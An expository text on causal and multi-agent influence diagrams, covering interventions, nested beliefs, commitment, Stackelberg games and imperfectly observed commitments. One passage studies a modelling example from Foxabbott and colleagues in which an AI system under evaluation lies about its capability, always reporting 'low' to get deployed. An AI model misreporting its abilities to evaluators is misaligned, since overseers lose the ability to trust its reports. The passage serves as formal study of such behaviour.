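Suppose an outsider promises the leader in the leader-follower game an extra 2 for playing B, and only the leader hears of the promise. Depending on the follower's move, B is now worth 3 or 5 to the leader and T is worth 2 or 4, so the leader plays B. The follower, unaware of the promise, expects T and should play L.

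| Who chooses first | Leader plays | Follower plays | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | B | L | 3, 0 |
| Leader | B | R | 5, 2 |

In the second row, the analyst correctly undoes the promise before the follower chooses. But the leader's rule is still in the graph, fixed at B, and the follower responds to it. The follower acts as if it knew about the promise, even though its list of visible interventions is empty.

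Whether this is a fault depends on the situation. In the job-market example, the firm may well know from past years how many candidates go to university, and a firm that hears of the rival's recruiting will combine the two facts. If the later agents could not have learned the earlier rules, one can instead solve the whole game separately for each agent, including only the interventions that agent sees. One then keeps only that agent's rule from each solution and combines the rules. This method gives B and L in the leader-follower game, and −4.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma if one again weights Alice's two equilibria equally.

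When there are several equilibria, solving the game separately can lead agents to settle on different ones. In the unchanged job-market game, a worker who expects the no-university equilibrium stays at home, and a firm that expects the all-university equilibrium may reject anyone without a degree. The worker then gets 0, which is not the worker's payoff in any equilibrium, even though no one has intervened. To avoid this, the analyst has to assume that agents with the same view of the game also expect the same equilibrium.

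Separate solutions also assume that each agent thinks everyone else sees what it sees. Alice could expect Bob to cooperate only if she thought he had heard about the reward.

### What Alice thinks Bob has heard

What Alice should do depends on who sees which intervention and on what she believes Bob has seen, and perhaps also on what she believes he thinks she has seen. The next table keeps the reward of 0 each and varies only these beliefs. "C" stands for cooperating and "D" for defecting.

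| Who has heard of the reward, and what they think | Alice | Bob | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has heard | D | D | −4 |
| Only Alice has, and she knows that Bob hasn't | D | D | −4 |
| Only Alice has, and she thinks it is common knowledge | C or D | D | −5 or −4 |
| Both have, but each thinks the other hasn't | D | D | −4 |
| Both have, and this is common knowledge | C or D | same as Alice | 0 or −4 |

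A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The second and third rows have the same pattern of visible interventions but different answers. The implementation in which Bob chooses first computes the second row, where Alice knows that Bob will defect. The published −4.5 is the answer for the third row, where Alice is mistaken about what Bob will do.

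Certainty matters a great deal here. Suppose Alice thinks Bob will cooperate with probability p, and let r be what mutual cooperation pays each player. Cooperating gives her pr − 5(1 − p), and defecting gives her −2(1 − p). She is willing to cooperate if

$$p\ge\frac{3}{3+r}$$

With r = 0, the right-hand side is 1, so she defects if she has even the slightest suspicion that Bob hasn't heard. With r = 1, she needs to be only 75% confident that he has. A designer who wants an incentive to work when the news may not reach everybody should therefore make it stronger than one that leaves the players indifferent.

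If the agents agree on the probability that each of them has heard about the intervention, an ordinary causal game can represent their doubts about who knows by including a chance variable for who receives the news. John Harsanyi introduced this method in the 1960s. It requires a common prior, which is a single probability distribution from which all the agents derive their beliefs by updating on what they have seen.

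### Influence diagrams with incomplete information

No common prior can make Alice certain of something that is false while Bob is certain of the truth. Foxabbott and colleagues drop the requirement in their *incomplete information MAIDs*. The basic unit is a *subjective MAID*, which consists of a game together with each agent's beliefs about which subjective MAID is the right one:

$$S=\big(\mathcal{M}^S,\,(P_i^S)_{i\in N}\big)$$

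Here $\mathcal{M}^S$ is an ordinary MAID, N is the set of agents, and $P_i^S$ gives the probability that agent i assigns to each subjective MAID in a set **S**. One member of **S**, written S*, is the true situation. The definition is circular on purpose, because a belief about S* includes a belief about what everybody believes in it. The only restriction is that agents know their own beliefs:

$$P_i^S\big(\{S'\in\mathbf{S}:P_i^{S'}=P_i^S\}\big)=1$$

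Three subjective MAIDs are enough for the mistaken Alice:

- S₀ has the original payoffs, and both players are certain of S₀.
- S₁ has the reward, and both players are certain of S₁.
- S* is the truth. Bob is certain of S₀ and Alice is certain of S₁.

If Alice instead knows that Bob hasn't heard, then in S* she is certain of S* itself and Bob is certain of S₀, so S₁ is not needed. In both cases, two or three objects encode an infinite chain of beliefs about beliefs. A standard MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of the truth.

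Foxabbott and colleagues use a running example of an AI system under evaluation. Its capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports high or low, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets a payoff of 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human is testing for honesty and can see the true capability. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

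The system misunderstands the test. It believes that the human can't see its capability and gets a payoff of 1 from deploying a weak system and −5 from deploying a strong one. It also believes that all this is common knowledge. The game it imagines has an equilibrium in which the system always reports low and the human deploys it whenever it reports low, since the human then gets 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 5 = 0.4, which is better than 0.

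In reality, the human sees the lie whenever the capability is high, and refuses to deploy. The system expects a payoff of 1 but gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while honesty would have earned it 1. The human gets 0.9 instead of 1. Together, their strategies are not an equilibrium of either the real game or the imagined one, so analysing either game alone would not predict them.

### Why Nash equilibrium is too weak here

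Incomplete information MAIDs have Nash equilibria if the set **S** and all the variables' ranges are finite and every agent has perfect recall, which are fairly mild conditions. But in these equilibria, each agent only has to play a best response according to its own beliefs. It may expect other agents to act in ways that make no sense given the beliefs it thinks they have.

In the evaluation example, the human's policy has to cover both the real test and the one that the system imagines. The human is certain of the real test, so the part of the policy for the imagined one doesn't affect the human's expected payoff and can be anything. If that part is to toss a coin to decide whether to deploy the system, the system gets the same payoff from any report, so always reporting low is a best response. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the system believes that the human would do best to deploy it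 every time but tosses a coin instead. Foxabbott and colleagues conclude that Nash equilibrium violates common knowledge of rationality. Empty threats are possible for the same reason, since a player's policy can be anything in situations that the player is certain won't occur.

Their alternative limits how far the reasoning goes. In a *depth-0* subjective MAID for Alice, Bob's decision rules are already fixed, so she faces an ordinary decision problem. At depth 1, she attributes a depth-0 model to Bob, works out his best response in it, and chooses her best response to that. The analyst assigns best responses from depth 0 upwards until every agent in the real game has a policy.

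Like the group-by-group algorithm, this method turns some agents into fixed parts of the environment, but it does so inside one agent's model of another. Alice can respond to a rule that Bob doesn't have, and she receives no information from the real Bob.

The method's result may depend heavily on its starting point. Suppose Alice and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma with r = 1 and have both heard of the reward. If the player at the bottom of Alice's hierarchy cooperates, the best response at every level above is to cooperate, and if that player defects, everyone above defects too. With finite depth, the modeller doesn't have to choose between the two equilibria, but must instead assume something about the simplest agent Alice can imagine. That requires evidence about how real agents think, which the structure of the game can't provide.

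### Computational cost

Applying or undoing an intervention takes little computation, because it changes only a few tables and arrows. Most of the computation goes into finding rational outcomes, which needs to be done once for each group of agents who see the same interventions. With n agents and m interventions, the number of groups is at most the smaller of n and 2^m.

Each of those rounds may take a lot of computation. Finding even one Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a generally fast method for problems in that class. Later rounds tend to be easier, since fixed rules leave fewer decisions to solve. But an analyst who wants all the answers has to follow every branch, and if each of k rounds has e equilibria, there can be e^k combinations.

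Beliefs about beliefs also increase the number of models to solve. With two agents who are each certain of one model, a hierarchy of depth k is a single chain of k + 1 decision problems. With n agents who each consider b models possible, each step down multiplies the number of models by up to b(n − 1). Three agents, two possible models and a depth of five therefore give up to 4⁵ = 1,024 models at the bottom. If many of these coincide, the analyst may be able to solve each distinct model only once.

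## Committing to a decision rule, and finding the best one

An agent makes a *commitment* when it fixes its decision rule before the others choose theirs. Mishra and colleagues represent this as the intervention do(Π¹ = π¹) on the mechanism variable of the *leader*, the agent that commits first. The intervention deletes the arrows into the leader's rule but keeps the arrow from that rule to the rule of the *follower*, the agent that chooses afterwards.

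In the leader-follower game, committing to B removes the loop between the two rules. The follower plays R, and the payoffs are 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, just as when a law known in advance forces the leader to play B. The commitment pays only because it changes the follower's reply. If the leader commits to B in secret, the follower still plays L and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2, but that is the payoff from T.)

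Because the leader picks the intervention, the analyst has to find the best one:

$$\max_{\pi^1}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\pi^1,\,\beta(\pi^1))}[U^1]$$

where β(π¹) is the follower's best response to π¹. Economists call the result a *Stackelberg outcome*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) recount in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, he used the model to argue that a firm with one competitor gains from being able to commit to a quantity of production.

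### Threats and promises

The leader fixes its rule first, but it doesn't have to act first. Suppose we add an arrow from the follower's decision to the leader's, so that the leader sees L or R before choosing T or B. The leader can then commit to a rule that reacts to the follower's move.

Without commitment, the leader plays T after either move, because T always gives it 1 more than B. The follower therefore plays L, and the payoffs are again 2 and 1. Committing to a rule beforehand changes what each move is worth to the follower:

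| Leader's rule | L is worth to follower | R is worth to follower | Follower plays | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always T | 1 | 0 | L | 2, 1 |
| Always B | 0 | 2 | R | 3, 2 |
| T after L, B after R | 1 | 2 | R | 3, 2 |
| B after L, T after R | 0 | 0 | either | 1, 0 or 4, 0 |
| B after L; after R, T with probability 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | R | 3.9, 0.2 |

"B after R" is a promise that rewards the follower for playing R. Keeping it gives the leader 3, where T would give 4. "B after L" is a threat, and carrying it out would also give the leader 1 less than playing T. But if the threat works, the follower never plays L, so the leader never has to carry it out. The last rule in the table combines the threat with a small promise and gives the leader almost 4. Neither the threat nor the promise would be credible without commitment, because the leader would always prefer to play T once the follower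 had moved.

Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, gives an algorithm for finding such rules in game trees that have no chance moves and in which players see all earlier moves. The leader commits to a pure rule. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Work back from the end points, listing the outcomes that the leader can bring about from each position. Where the leader moves, this list includes everything on the lists of the branches. Where another player moves, an outcome stays on the list only if, on every other branch, the leader can hold that player to a payoff no higher than this outcome gives.
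2. At the start of the tree, pick the outcome on the list that is best for the leader.
3. Work forward again, committing to the actions that lead to this outcome and, on the branches that the other players should avoid, to the actions that punish them most.

In our example, the leader can hold the follower to 0 after either move, so all four outcomes are on the list. The algorithm picks (T, R), where the leader gets 4, assuming an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers.

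### Committing to a mixture

Now return to the original game, in which neither player sees the other's action. The leader can commit to playing T with probability p, and the follower learns p but not the action. For the follower, L is worth p and R is worth 2(1 − p). It prefers R if

$$2(1-p)>p,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p<\tfrac{2}{3}$$

If the follower plays R, the leader gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. If the follower plays L, the leader gets 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. The leader therefore wants the highest p at which the follower still plays R.

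| Probability of T | Follower plays | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | 3 | 2 |
| ½ | R | 3½ | 1 |
| 0.65 | R | 3.65 | 0.7 |
| ⅔ | either | 11/3 with R, 5/3 with L | ⅔ |
| 0.7 | L | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | L | 2 | 1 |

The best commitment is to play T with probability ⅔, which gives the leader 11/3. Mishra and colleagues get the same answer using a formula in which an indifferent follower plays R, but they don't point out that the result depends on this. If the follower broke the tie with L, the leader would get only 5/3 at p = ⅔. The leader could still get 11/3 − ε by choosing p = ⅔ − ε, and so come arbitrarily close to 11/3 without reaching it.

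Letchford, like Sauerberg and Oesterheld, assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which guarantees that a best commitment exists. We can also justify the assumption by treating the choice of p as the first move of a larger game. If the follower sometimes answered p = ⅔ with L, the leader would have no best choice of p, because it could always gain by moving a little closer to ⅔, and the larger game would have no equilibrium. So the follower plays R at the tie in the larger game's only subgame perfect equilibrium.

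Some ties can't be removed by a small change in p. For example, if the follower got 1 in all four cells, it would be indifferent whatever the leader did, and a leader who committed to T would get anything from 2 to 4. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that the leader's possible payoffs always form an interval, which is a single value in generic games (those without coincidences of this kind).

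Committing to B with certainty makes both players better off than in the Nash equilibrium, but the best mixture leaves the follower with ⅔, less than its equilibrium payoff of 1. The follower gets its equilibrium payoff at p = ½, so any further gain for the leader leaves the follower worse off than in equilibrium.

A mixture helps only if the follower can't see the result of the leader's random draw. Suppose the leader draws T or B first and then announces the result as a pure commitment. The follower answers T with L and B with R, so the leader's expected payoff is 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p, and the leader should just announce B. Letchford warns against confusing commitment to a mixture with randomising over pure commitments.

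Security services use mixtures because an attacker may learn the usual pattern of patrols but not today's schedule. Letchford reports that Los Angeles International Airport has used a program based on this model since 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols. The US Federal Air Marshal Service followed in 2009 and the Coast Guard in Boston in 2011.

### Mistakes about the follower's payoffs

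The best commitment in the leader-follower game is risky because setting p slightly above ⅔ lowers the leader's payoff by almost 2, while setting it slightly below loses very little. A leader that isn't sure of the follower's payoffs should therefore set p somewhat below ⅔.

The follower may also have a reason to mislead the leader about those payoffs. Chen, Deng and Li (2025) study this problem in *Optimal private payoff manipulation against commitment in extensive-form games*. In the leader-follower game, suppose the follower claims that (B, R) is worth only ¼ to it instead of 2. The leader then expects the follower to play R as long as ¼(1 − p) ≥ p, and commits to p = ⅕. The follower plays R and gets 2 · ⅘ = 1.6, more than twice the ⅔ it would have got by telling the truth. The leader gets 3.2 instead of 11/3. This is still more than it would get without commitment, so it may never find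 out that the follower lied.

### One linear program for each reply

For larger games, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method in 2006. It considers the follower's pure replies one at a time. For each reply b, it asks which mixture σ over the leader's actions is best for the leader, among the mixtures to which b is a best response:

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \sum_a \sigma(a)\,u^1(a,b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \sigma(a)\,u^2(a,b)\ \ge\ \sum_a \sigma(a)\,u^2(a,b')\ \text{ for every } b'$$

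The probabilities σ(a) must also be non-negative and add up to 1. This is a *linear program*, a maximisation in which the objective and the constraints are all linear, and standard software solves it quickly. The program may have no solution for some replies, because no mixture makes them best. The leader compares the remaining solutions and takes the one with the highest value. The leader can ignore mixed replies, since a follower who knows σ has no reason to randomise.

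The leader-follower game has two programs. The program for L maximises 1 + p subject to p ≥ ⅔, which gives p = 1 and a payoff of 2. The program for R maximises 3 + p subject to p ≤ ⅔, which gives p = ⅔ and a payoff of 11/3. Ties are treated favourably because the "≥" in the constraint allows b to be one of several equally good replies.

If the payoff tables are given in full, finding the best commitment takes time polynomial in their size. As far as anyone knows, this is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium. The leader also avoids the problem of choosing among equilibria.

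Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method to leaders that can also promise payments. In their example, the leader has a dominant action and gets 0 in the only Nash equilibrium. It commits to playing the dominant action only ⅔ of the time, and to paying the follower 1 whenever it plays that action and the follower chooses the reply the leader wants. This gives the leader an expected payoff of ⅓. Neither the payment nor the mixture alone can give it a positive payoff. In a causal game, the promise of payment would be an intervention on the utility tables, and the mixture would be an intervention on the leader's rule.

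### A hiring rule for the firm

The method also works for the job-market game, where the firm is the leader even though the worker acts first. The firm commits to hiring graduates with probability h and other candidates with probability k. Each of the worker's pure rules counts as one reply, so there are four programs.

If everybody goes to university, the firm's expected payoff is h − ½, which is at most ½. If nobody goes, it is k − ½, again at most ½. No hiring rule can make lazy workers go and hard workers stay away. The remaining reply, in which only hard workers go, requires

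$$5h-1\ge 5k\quad\text{and}\quad 5k\ge 5h-2$$

so that a degree raises the chance of a job by at least 0.2 and at most 0.4. The firm's expected payoff is then

$$\tfrac12\big(3h-(1-h)\big)+\tfrac12(-2k)=2h-k-\tfrac12$$

The firm's payoff is highest at h = 1 and k = 0.6, where it gets 0.9, compared with only ½ in every Nash equilibrium. The firm gains by hiring 60% of the candidates without a degree, even though it knows all of them are lazy. If it hired fewer of them, lazy workers would also go to university, and the degree would no longer separate the two groups.

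The same hiring rule also appears in one of the all-university Nash equilibria. Under this rule, a lazy worker gets 3 with or without a degree, and if the worker chooses university, the firm gets ½. Hiring 61% of non-graduates instead of 60% removes the tie and lowers the firm's payoff by only 0.01.

If the worker leads instead, their best commitment is never to go to university. The firm then hires everyone, and the worker gets 5. That is no more than the worker gets in the no-university equilibrium, but commitment rules out the other equilibria.

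### Sequential games

Treating a whole rule as one reply soon becomes impractical. A follower that observes ten yes-or-no variables before choosing between two actions has 2^1024 pure rules. In *Computing optimal strategies to commit to in extensive-form games* (2010), Letchford and Conitzer studied which sequential games allow a faster method. Letchford's thesis includes their results. Some of the problems are *NP-hard*, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

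| Sequential game | Pure commitment | Mixed commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, two players, no chance, all moves visible | polynomial | polynomial |
| The same with three or more players | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Two players, but different paths can lead to the same position | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Games with chance moves | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Games with hidden moves | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the third row, the leader must commit to the same behaviour at a position regardless of how the players reached it. Making a separate copy of the position for each way of reaching it would turn the game into a tree, but this could make the game exponentially larger and would let the leader behave differently at each copy.

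Most causal games of practical interest have chance variables and agents who can't see everything, which puts them in the last two rows. Particular games can still be solved, as the job-market example shows, and researchers have found ways to reduce the work. For example, *Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* represents strategies more compactly to avoid the exponentially large linear programs of the standard approach.

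Letchford notes that even in a one-round game, the best mixed commitment is NP-hard to compute when the follower has many possible types and only the follower knows which one it is. In the worker's case, the types are the two temperaments. If the leader knows the probability of each type, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of n of the optimum, where n is the number of types, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee better unless P = NP.

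### When leading pays

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that in a two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixture does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The basic reason is simple. The leader can commit to its own equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response to it. If the follower has other best responses, it picks the one that the leader likes most.

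The theorem also covers correlated equilibria. Given that the random signal recommends b to the follower, the leader's action follows a mixture to which b is a best response, so the leader could commit to that mixture openly. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over the possible recommendations, so at least one recommendation gives a payoff no lower than that average.

These arguments don't carry over to pure commitments. A leader who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors loses to paper and gets −1, while mixing the three actions equally gives it 0. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that in a two-player game without degenerate ties, if an optimal commitment is pure, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's reply. The only Nash equilibrium of the leader-follower game gives the leader 2, so we could have known that the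 best commitment would be a mixture without calculating its payoff of 11/3.

Letchford measures the value of commitment by ratios. In the leader-follower game, pure commitment multiplies the leader's equilibrium payoff by 3/2 and mixed commitment by 11/6. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) examines how large such gains can be in extreme cases and how large they are on average in randomly generated games. The ratios need cautious interpretation, since adding 10 to all of the leader's payoffs would change the ratios without changing anybody's behaviour.

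A player can do better by leading than in simultaneous play and still do worse than the follower, or worse than it would do *as* the follower. In rock-paper-scissors, any player would rather respond to a visible action than commit to one. In the leader-follower game, the column player gets 1 by leading, the same as in the Nash equilibrium, because the row player answers everything with T. As the follower, the column player gets 2 if the row player can only make pure commitments, but ⅔ if the row player can commit to its best mixture.

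Whether a firm does better by leading or following depends on what the firms choose. Suppose two firms produce at no cost and the market price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose quantities simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one leads, it produces 6 and earns 18, while the follower produces 3 and earns 9. Now suppose the firms set prices instead, and each firm's sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they choose simultaneously, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one leads, it charges about 4.29 and earns 32.14, while the follower charges about 4.07 and earns 33.15. Both firms therefore earn more when one leads on price, but each would rather follow.

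According to *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, most of the two-player conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. The followers then respond to each other as well as to the leader.

### What keeps the arrows cut

Writing do(Π¹ = B) assumes, without specifying a mechanism, that the leader can't go back on its commitment. The leader has a reason to reconsider, since its payoff from T is 1 higher whatever the follower does, so something outside the original game has to hold it to B.

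The economist Thomas Schelling described several ways of binding oneself in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one example, a buyer wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to them. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that they won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if they do. A higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000, so the seller has to believe they will refuse it. The buyer has improved their bargaining position by making one of their options worse.

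Removing an option can have the same effect. In a Cold War example from Harvard's course notes *Extensive-Form Games* (2026), the USSR gives up the option to compromise if the US responds to its move, which raises the USSR's equilibrium payoff from 1 to 2.

Schelling's bet also works in the leader-follower game. Suppose the leader must pay a forfeit f to a third party if it plays T. T is then worth 2 − f against L and 4 − f against R, while B is still worth 1 and 3. If f is greater than 1, B is better against both, so the follower plays R and the leader gets 3 without paying the forfeit. The bet is an intervention on the leader's utility table. The leader still chooses freely, but its best choice is now B whatever the follower does, so the result is the same as if we had cut the arrows into its rule.

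A simple forfeit can't enforce the ⅔ mixture. The leader will randomise only if T and B are equally good, which requires f = 1. It then pays the forfeit whenever it plays T, and ends up with 3 on average. To get 11/3, it needs a contract that depends on a random draw. For example, a third party could privately tell the leader which action to play, choosing T with probability ⅔ and B otherwise, and collect the forfeit only if the leader plays T after being told to play B. With f greater than 1, the leader follows the instructions and never pays.

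Arranging such a contract may cost something. Given its equilibrium payoff of 2, the leader should pay at most 1 for the ability to commit to B, and at most 5/3 for the ability to commit to the best mixture. Letchford's model assigns a cost to commitment at each position, which is infinite where commitment is impossible.

### Plans that the leader can revise

Suppose the leader announces B but can change its mind before play. Changing its mind amounts to an inverse intervention, which restores the arrows into the leader's rule, so the leader plays T. The outcome depends on whether the follower foresees this:

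| Can the leader revise B? | What the follower believes | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | B is binding | B, R | 3, 2 |
| no | the leader will revise it | B, L | 1, 0 |
| yes | B is binding | T, R | 4, 0 |
| yes | the leader will revise it | T, L | 2, 1 |

If the follower knows that the leader can revise its plan, the follower ignores the announcement and plays L. The outcome is again (T, L), the equilibrium without commitment.

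Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They call a plan *inconsistent* if it is best at the outset but the government would want to abandon it later. For example, a government may want to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, and announce that it won't build dams to protect any houses there. But if people build anyway, protecting the houses becomes the best policy. People foresee this and build. The government therefore gets a worse outcome by choosing the best policy at each moment than it would by binding itself, even if it wants what is best for the public and everyone is well informed.

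Monetary policy, another of their examples, has the same structure as the leader-follower game. The leader is the central bank, which chooses high (T) or low (B) inflation, and the follower is workers, who make large (L) or modest (R) wage claims. The bank would most like modest claims followed by surprise inflation. Workers who expect this make large claims, and the bank ends up with inflation that everyone expected. If the bank could bind itself to low inflation, both sides would be better off.

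The firm in the job-market game faces the same temptation. Once only the hard workers have gone to university, it would like to reject every candidate without a degree, which would raise its payoff from 0.9 to 1.5. If workers foresee this, the lazy ones go to university too, and the firm's payoff is only 0.5.

Commitments can also be partly binding. Suppose the leader commits to B, but both players know that with probability s the leader will get a chance to revise, and the follower can't see whether it does. The leader plays T whenever it can revise, so to the follower, this is the same as a commitment to play T with probability s. If s is at most ⅔, the follower plays R and the leader gets 3 + s. A known chance to revise therefore helps the leader up to s = ⅔, where it is as good as the best mixture. If s is above ⅔, the follower plays L and the leader gets 1 + s. With s = 0.8, for example,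 the leader gets 1.8, less than the 2 it would get without any commitment, because it has to play B one time in five.

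## What the follower must observe for a commitment to work

A commitment helps the leader only by changing the follower's reply, so its value depends on what the follower can see. The table compares versions of the leader-follower game that have the same payoffs and differ only in the follower's information.

| What the leader does | What the follower sees | Follower's reply | Leader | Follower |
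|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses freely (T) | nothing | L | 2 | 1 |
| Commits to B | nothing | L | 1 | 0 |
| Commits to B | the action | R | 3 | 2 |
| Commits to T with probability ⅔ | the rule but not the action | R | 11/3 | ⅔ |
| Commits to T with probability ⅔ | the rule and the action | L after T, R after B | 7/3 | 4/3 |

The fourth row shows the best mixture, with the tie broken in the leader's favour. If the follower also sees the action, the leader gains nothing by randomising, because its payoff is then an average of the 2 it gets from T and the 3 it gets from B. The leader can therefore gain from randomising only if the follower sees the probabilities but not the action drawn.

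In the second row, the commitment is secret, which Mishra and colleagues represent by putting it after both policy choices in their ordered list of interventions. The leader loses by committing here, and in no game can a secret commitment improve on the equilibrium for the leader. The follower's reply stays the same, and in equilibrium the leader is already playing a best response to it.

A leader who has committed to B therefore wants the follower to know. Suppose the leader can prove its action to the follower, but doing so reduces its payoff by k. If it shows no proof, the follower assumes T, since a leader who plays B without proof gets only 1. Playing B and proving it gives the leader 3 − k, so it does this whenever k is less than 1. The follower doesn't need to watch the leader if the leader can prove what it did.

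### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Suppose instead that the follower sees a signal, "t" or "b", which reports the leader's action but is wrong with probability e. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a very small e eliminates the first mover's advantage when equilibria are restricted to pure policies.

The only pure equilibrium has the leader playing T and the follower playing L after either signal, with payoffs of 2 and 1, as if the follower saw nothing. The leader can't always play B in equilibrium. Players in equilibrium know each other's policies, so the follower would play R after "b" and also after "t", since it would conclude that "t" was wrong. The leader's action would then have no effect on the reply, and the leader could get 4 instead of 3 by playing T.

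With a perfect signal, the argument fails at the second step. A follower who expects B never sees "t", so planning to answer "t" with L doesn't reduce the follower's payoff, and that plan keeps the leader at B. If the signal can be wrong, "t" has positive probability even when the leader plays B, and the plan would reduce the follower's payoff whenever an error occurred.

The mechanised graph shows the same change. Noise puts a chance variable, the signal, between the leader's decision and the follower's. The follower's utility still depends on the leader's actual action, which the follower no longer sees. This reopens the path Π¹ → D¹ → U², so the strategic test again gives an arrow from the leader's rule to the follower's. The two rules now form a loop, so the follower's decision can't be solved separately and subgame perfection excludes no equilibria. Playing L after "b", which was an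 empty threat when the follower could see B, is now a sensible reply for a follower who is sure that the leader played T.

### The three equilibria at ten per cent noise

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on the restriction to pure policies. The game he analysed always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the perfectly observed outcome when the noise is small.

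We can find the mixed equilibria of the leader-follower game with e = 0.1 in two steps. First, the leader must be indifferent between T and B. T gives it 1 more than B against either reply, and R gives it 2 more than L whichever action it takes. So B has to raise the probability of R by ½. Playing B instead of T raises the probability of the signal "b" from 0.1 to 0.9, which is an increase of 0.8. The follower must therefore play R more often after "b" than after "t", by

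$$\frac{1/2}{0.8}=\frac{5}{8}$$

Second, the follower must be willing to randomise after one of the signals, which requires it to believe that the leader played B with probability ⅓. It can't believe this after both signals, since "b" makes B more likely than "t" does. So the follower either randomises after "b" and plays L after "t", or randomises after "t" and plays R after "b". Each case determines how often the leader plays B.

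| Equilibrium | Leader plays B | Follower plays R after "t" | Follower plays R after "b" | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | never | never | never | 2 | 1 |
| Low commitment | 1/19 | never | ⅝ | 2.125 | 18/19 |
| High commitment | 9/11 | ⅜ | always | 2.875 | 18/11 |

To check the last row, suppose the follower sees "t". The leader plays B and this signal wrongly appears with probability 9/11 · 0.1 = 0.9/11. The leader plays T and it correctly appears with probability 2/11 · 0.9 = 1.8/11. Given "t", B therefore has probability ⅓, as required. The leader gets 2 + 2(0.9 · ⅜ + 0.1) = 2.875 from T and 1 + 2(0.1 · ⅜ + 0.9) = 2.875 from B.

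For other error rates, the leader plays B with probability (1 − e)/(1 + e) in the high-commitment equilibrium, and its payoff is

$$4-\frac{1-e}{1-2e}$$

This is 2.5 when e is ¼ and about 2.99 when e is 0.01. As the noise vanishes, it tends to 3, while the low-commitment payoff, 2 + e/(1 − 2e), tends to 2.

Both mixed equilibria disappear when e is between ¼ and ¾. In that range, the leader's action changes the signal too rarely to make B worthwhile, even if the follower always trusts the signal. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, used the solver Gambit to find the same limits for Bagwell's own example. The high-commitment equilibrium exists there if the signal is at least 75% accurate, or at most 25% accurate, in which case the follower can read it backwards. The limits agree because each of the leader's payoffs in Bagwell's example is 2 higher than in our game.

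### Which of them to expect

Bagwell's argument and the reply to it are both correct, so the disagreement is about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens combine parts of two earlier theories of equilibrium selection into one that selects the high-commitment equilibrium, which both players also prefer here. One reason to doubt this equilibrium is that the follower must play R after "t" exactly ⅜ of the time. The follower is indifferent, so it has no reason to choose that proportion, which is needed only to keep the leader indifferent. The pure equilibrium doesn't have this problem, because each player would lose by deviating.

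Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object to a different part of Bagwell's argument. In that argument, the follower ignores the signal because it is already certain what the leader did. They consider this unrealistic, since people are always a little unsure about another person's rationality, preferences or beliefs, and a follower with any such doubt can learn from the signal.

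How much doubt the follower needs depends on the noise. Suppose the leader does the opposite of what it intended with probability δ, and the follower knows this. A follower who sees "t" must then weigh a wrong signal against a slip by the leader. It acts on the signal, whatever it thinks the leader intended, if

$$\delta>\frac{2e}{1+e}$$

or roughly if slips are twice as common as wrong signals. (The condition for acting on "b" is weaker.) The leader then intends B, provided e is below ¼, and this is the only equilibrium. With an error rate of 1% and slips 2% of the time, the leader gets about 2.96. With an error rate of 10%, slips would have to occur more than 18% of the time. So "a small amount of doubt" restores commitment when the signal is very good, but a poor signal needs a lot of doubt.

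### Seeing nothing is better than seeing wrongly

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer study another kind of noise, in which the follower sees the leader's action with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. Only the follower knows whether it has seen the action.

In the leader-follower game, suppose the follower sees the leader's action with probability p, and expects B and plays R when it sees nothing. B then gives the leader 3. T gives the leader 2 if the follower sees the action and 4 if not, which averages 4 − 2p. B is therefore at least as good as T if p ≥ ½. The leader can get the full 3 in a pure-policy equilibrium even if the follower misses the action half the time, but not if the follower instead gets a signal that is wrong one time in a hundred.

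The difference comes from how the follower interprets surprising evidence. A follower who expects B but sees T knows that the leader played T, and punishes it with L. If the follower instead receives only the signal "t", it assumes the signal is wrong. So when a commitment is described as "imperfectly observed", it matters whether the follower's information can be false or only missing.

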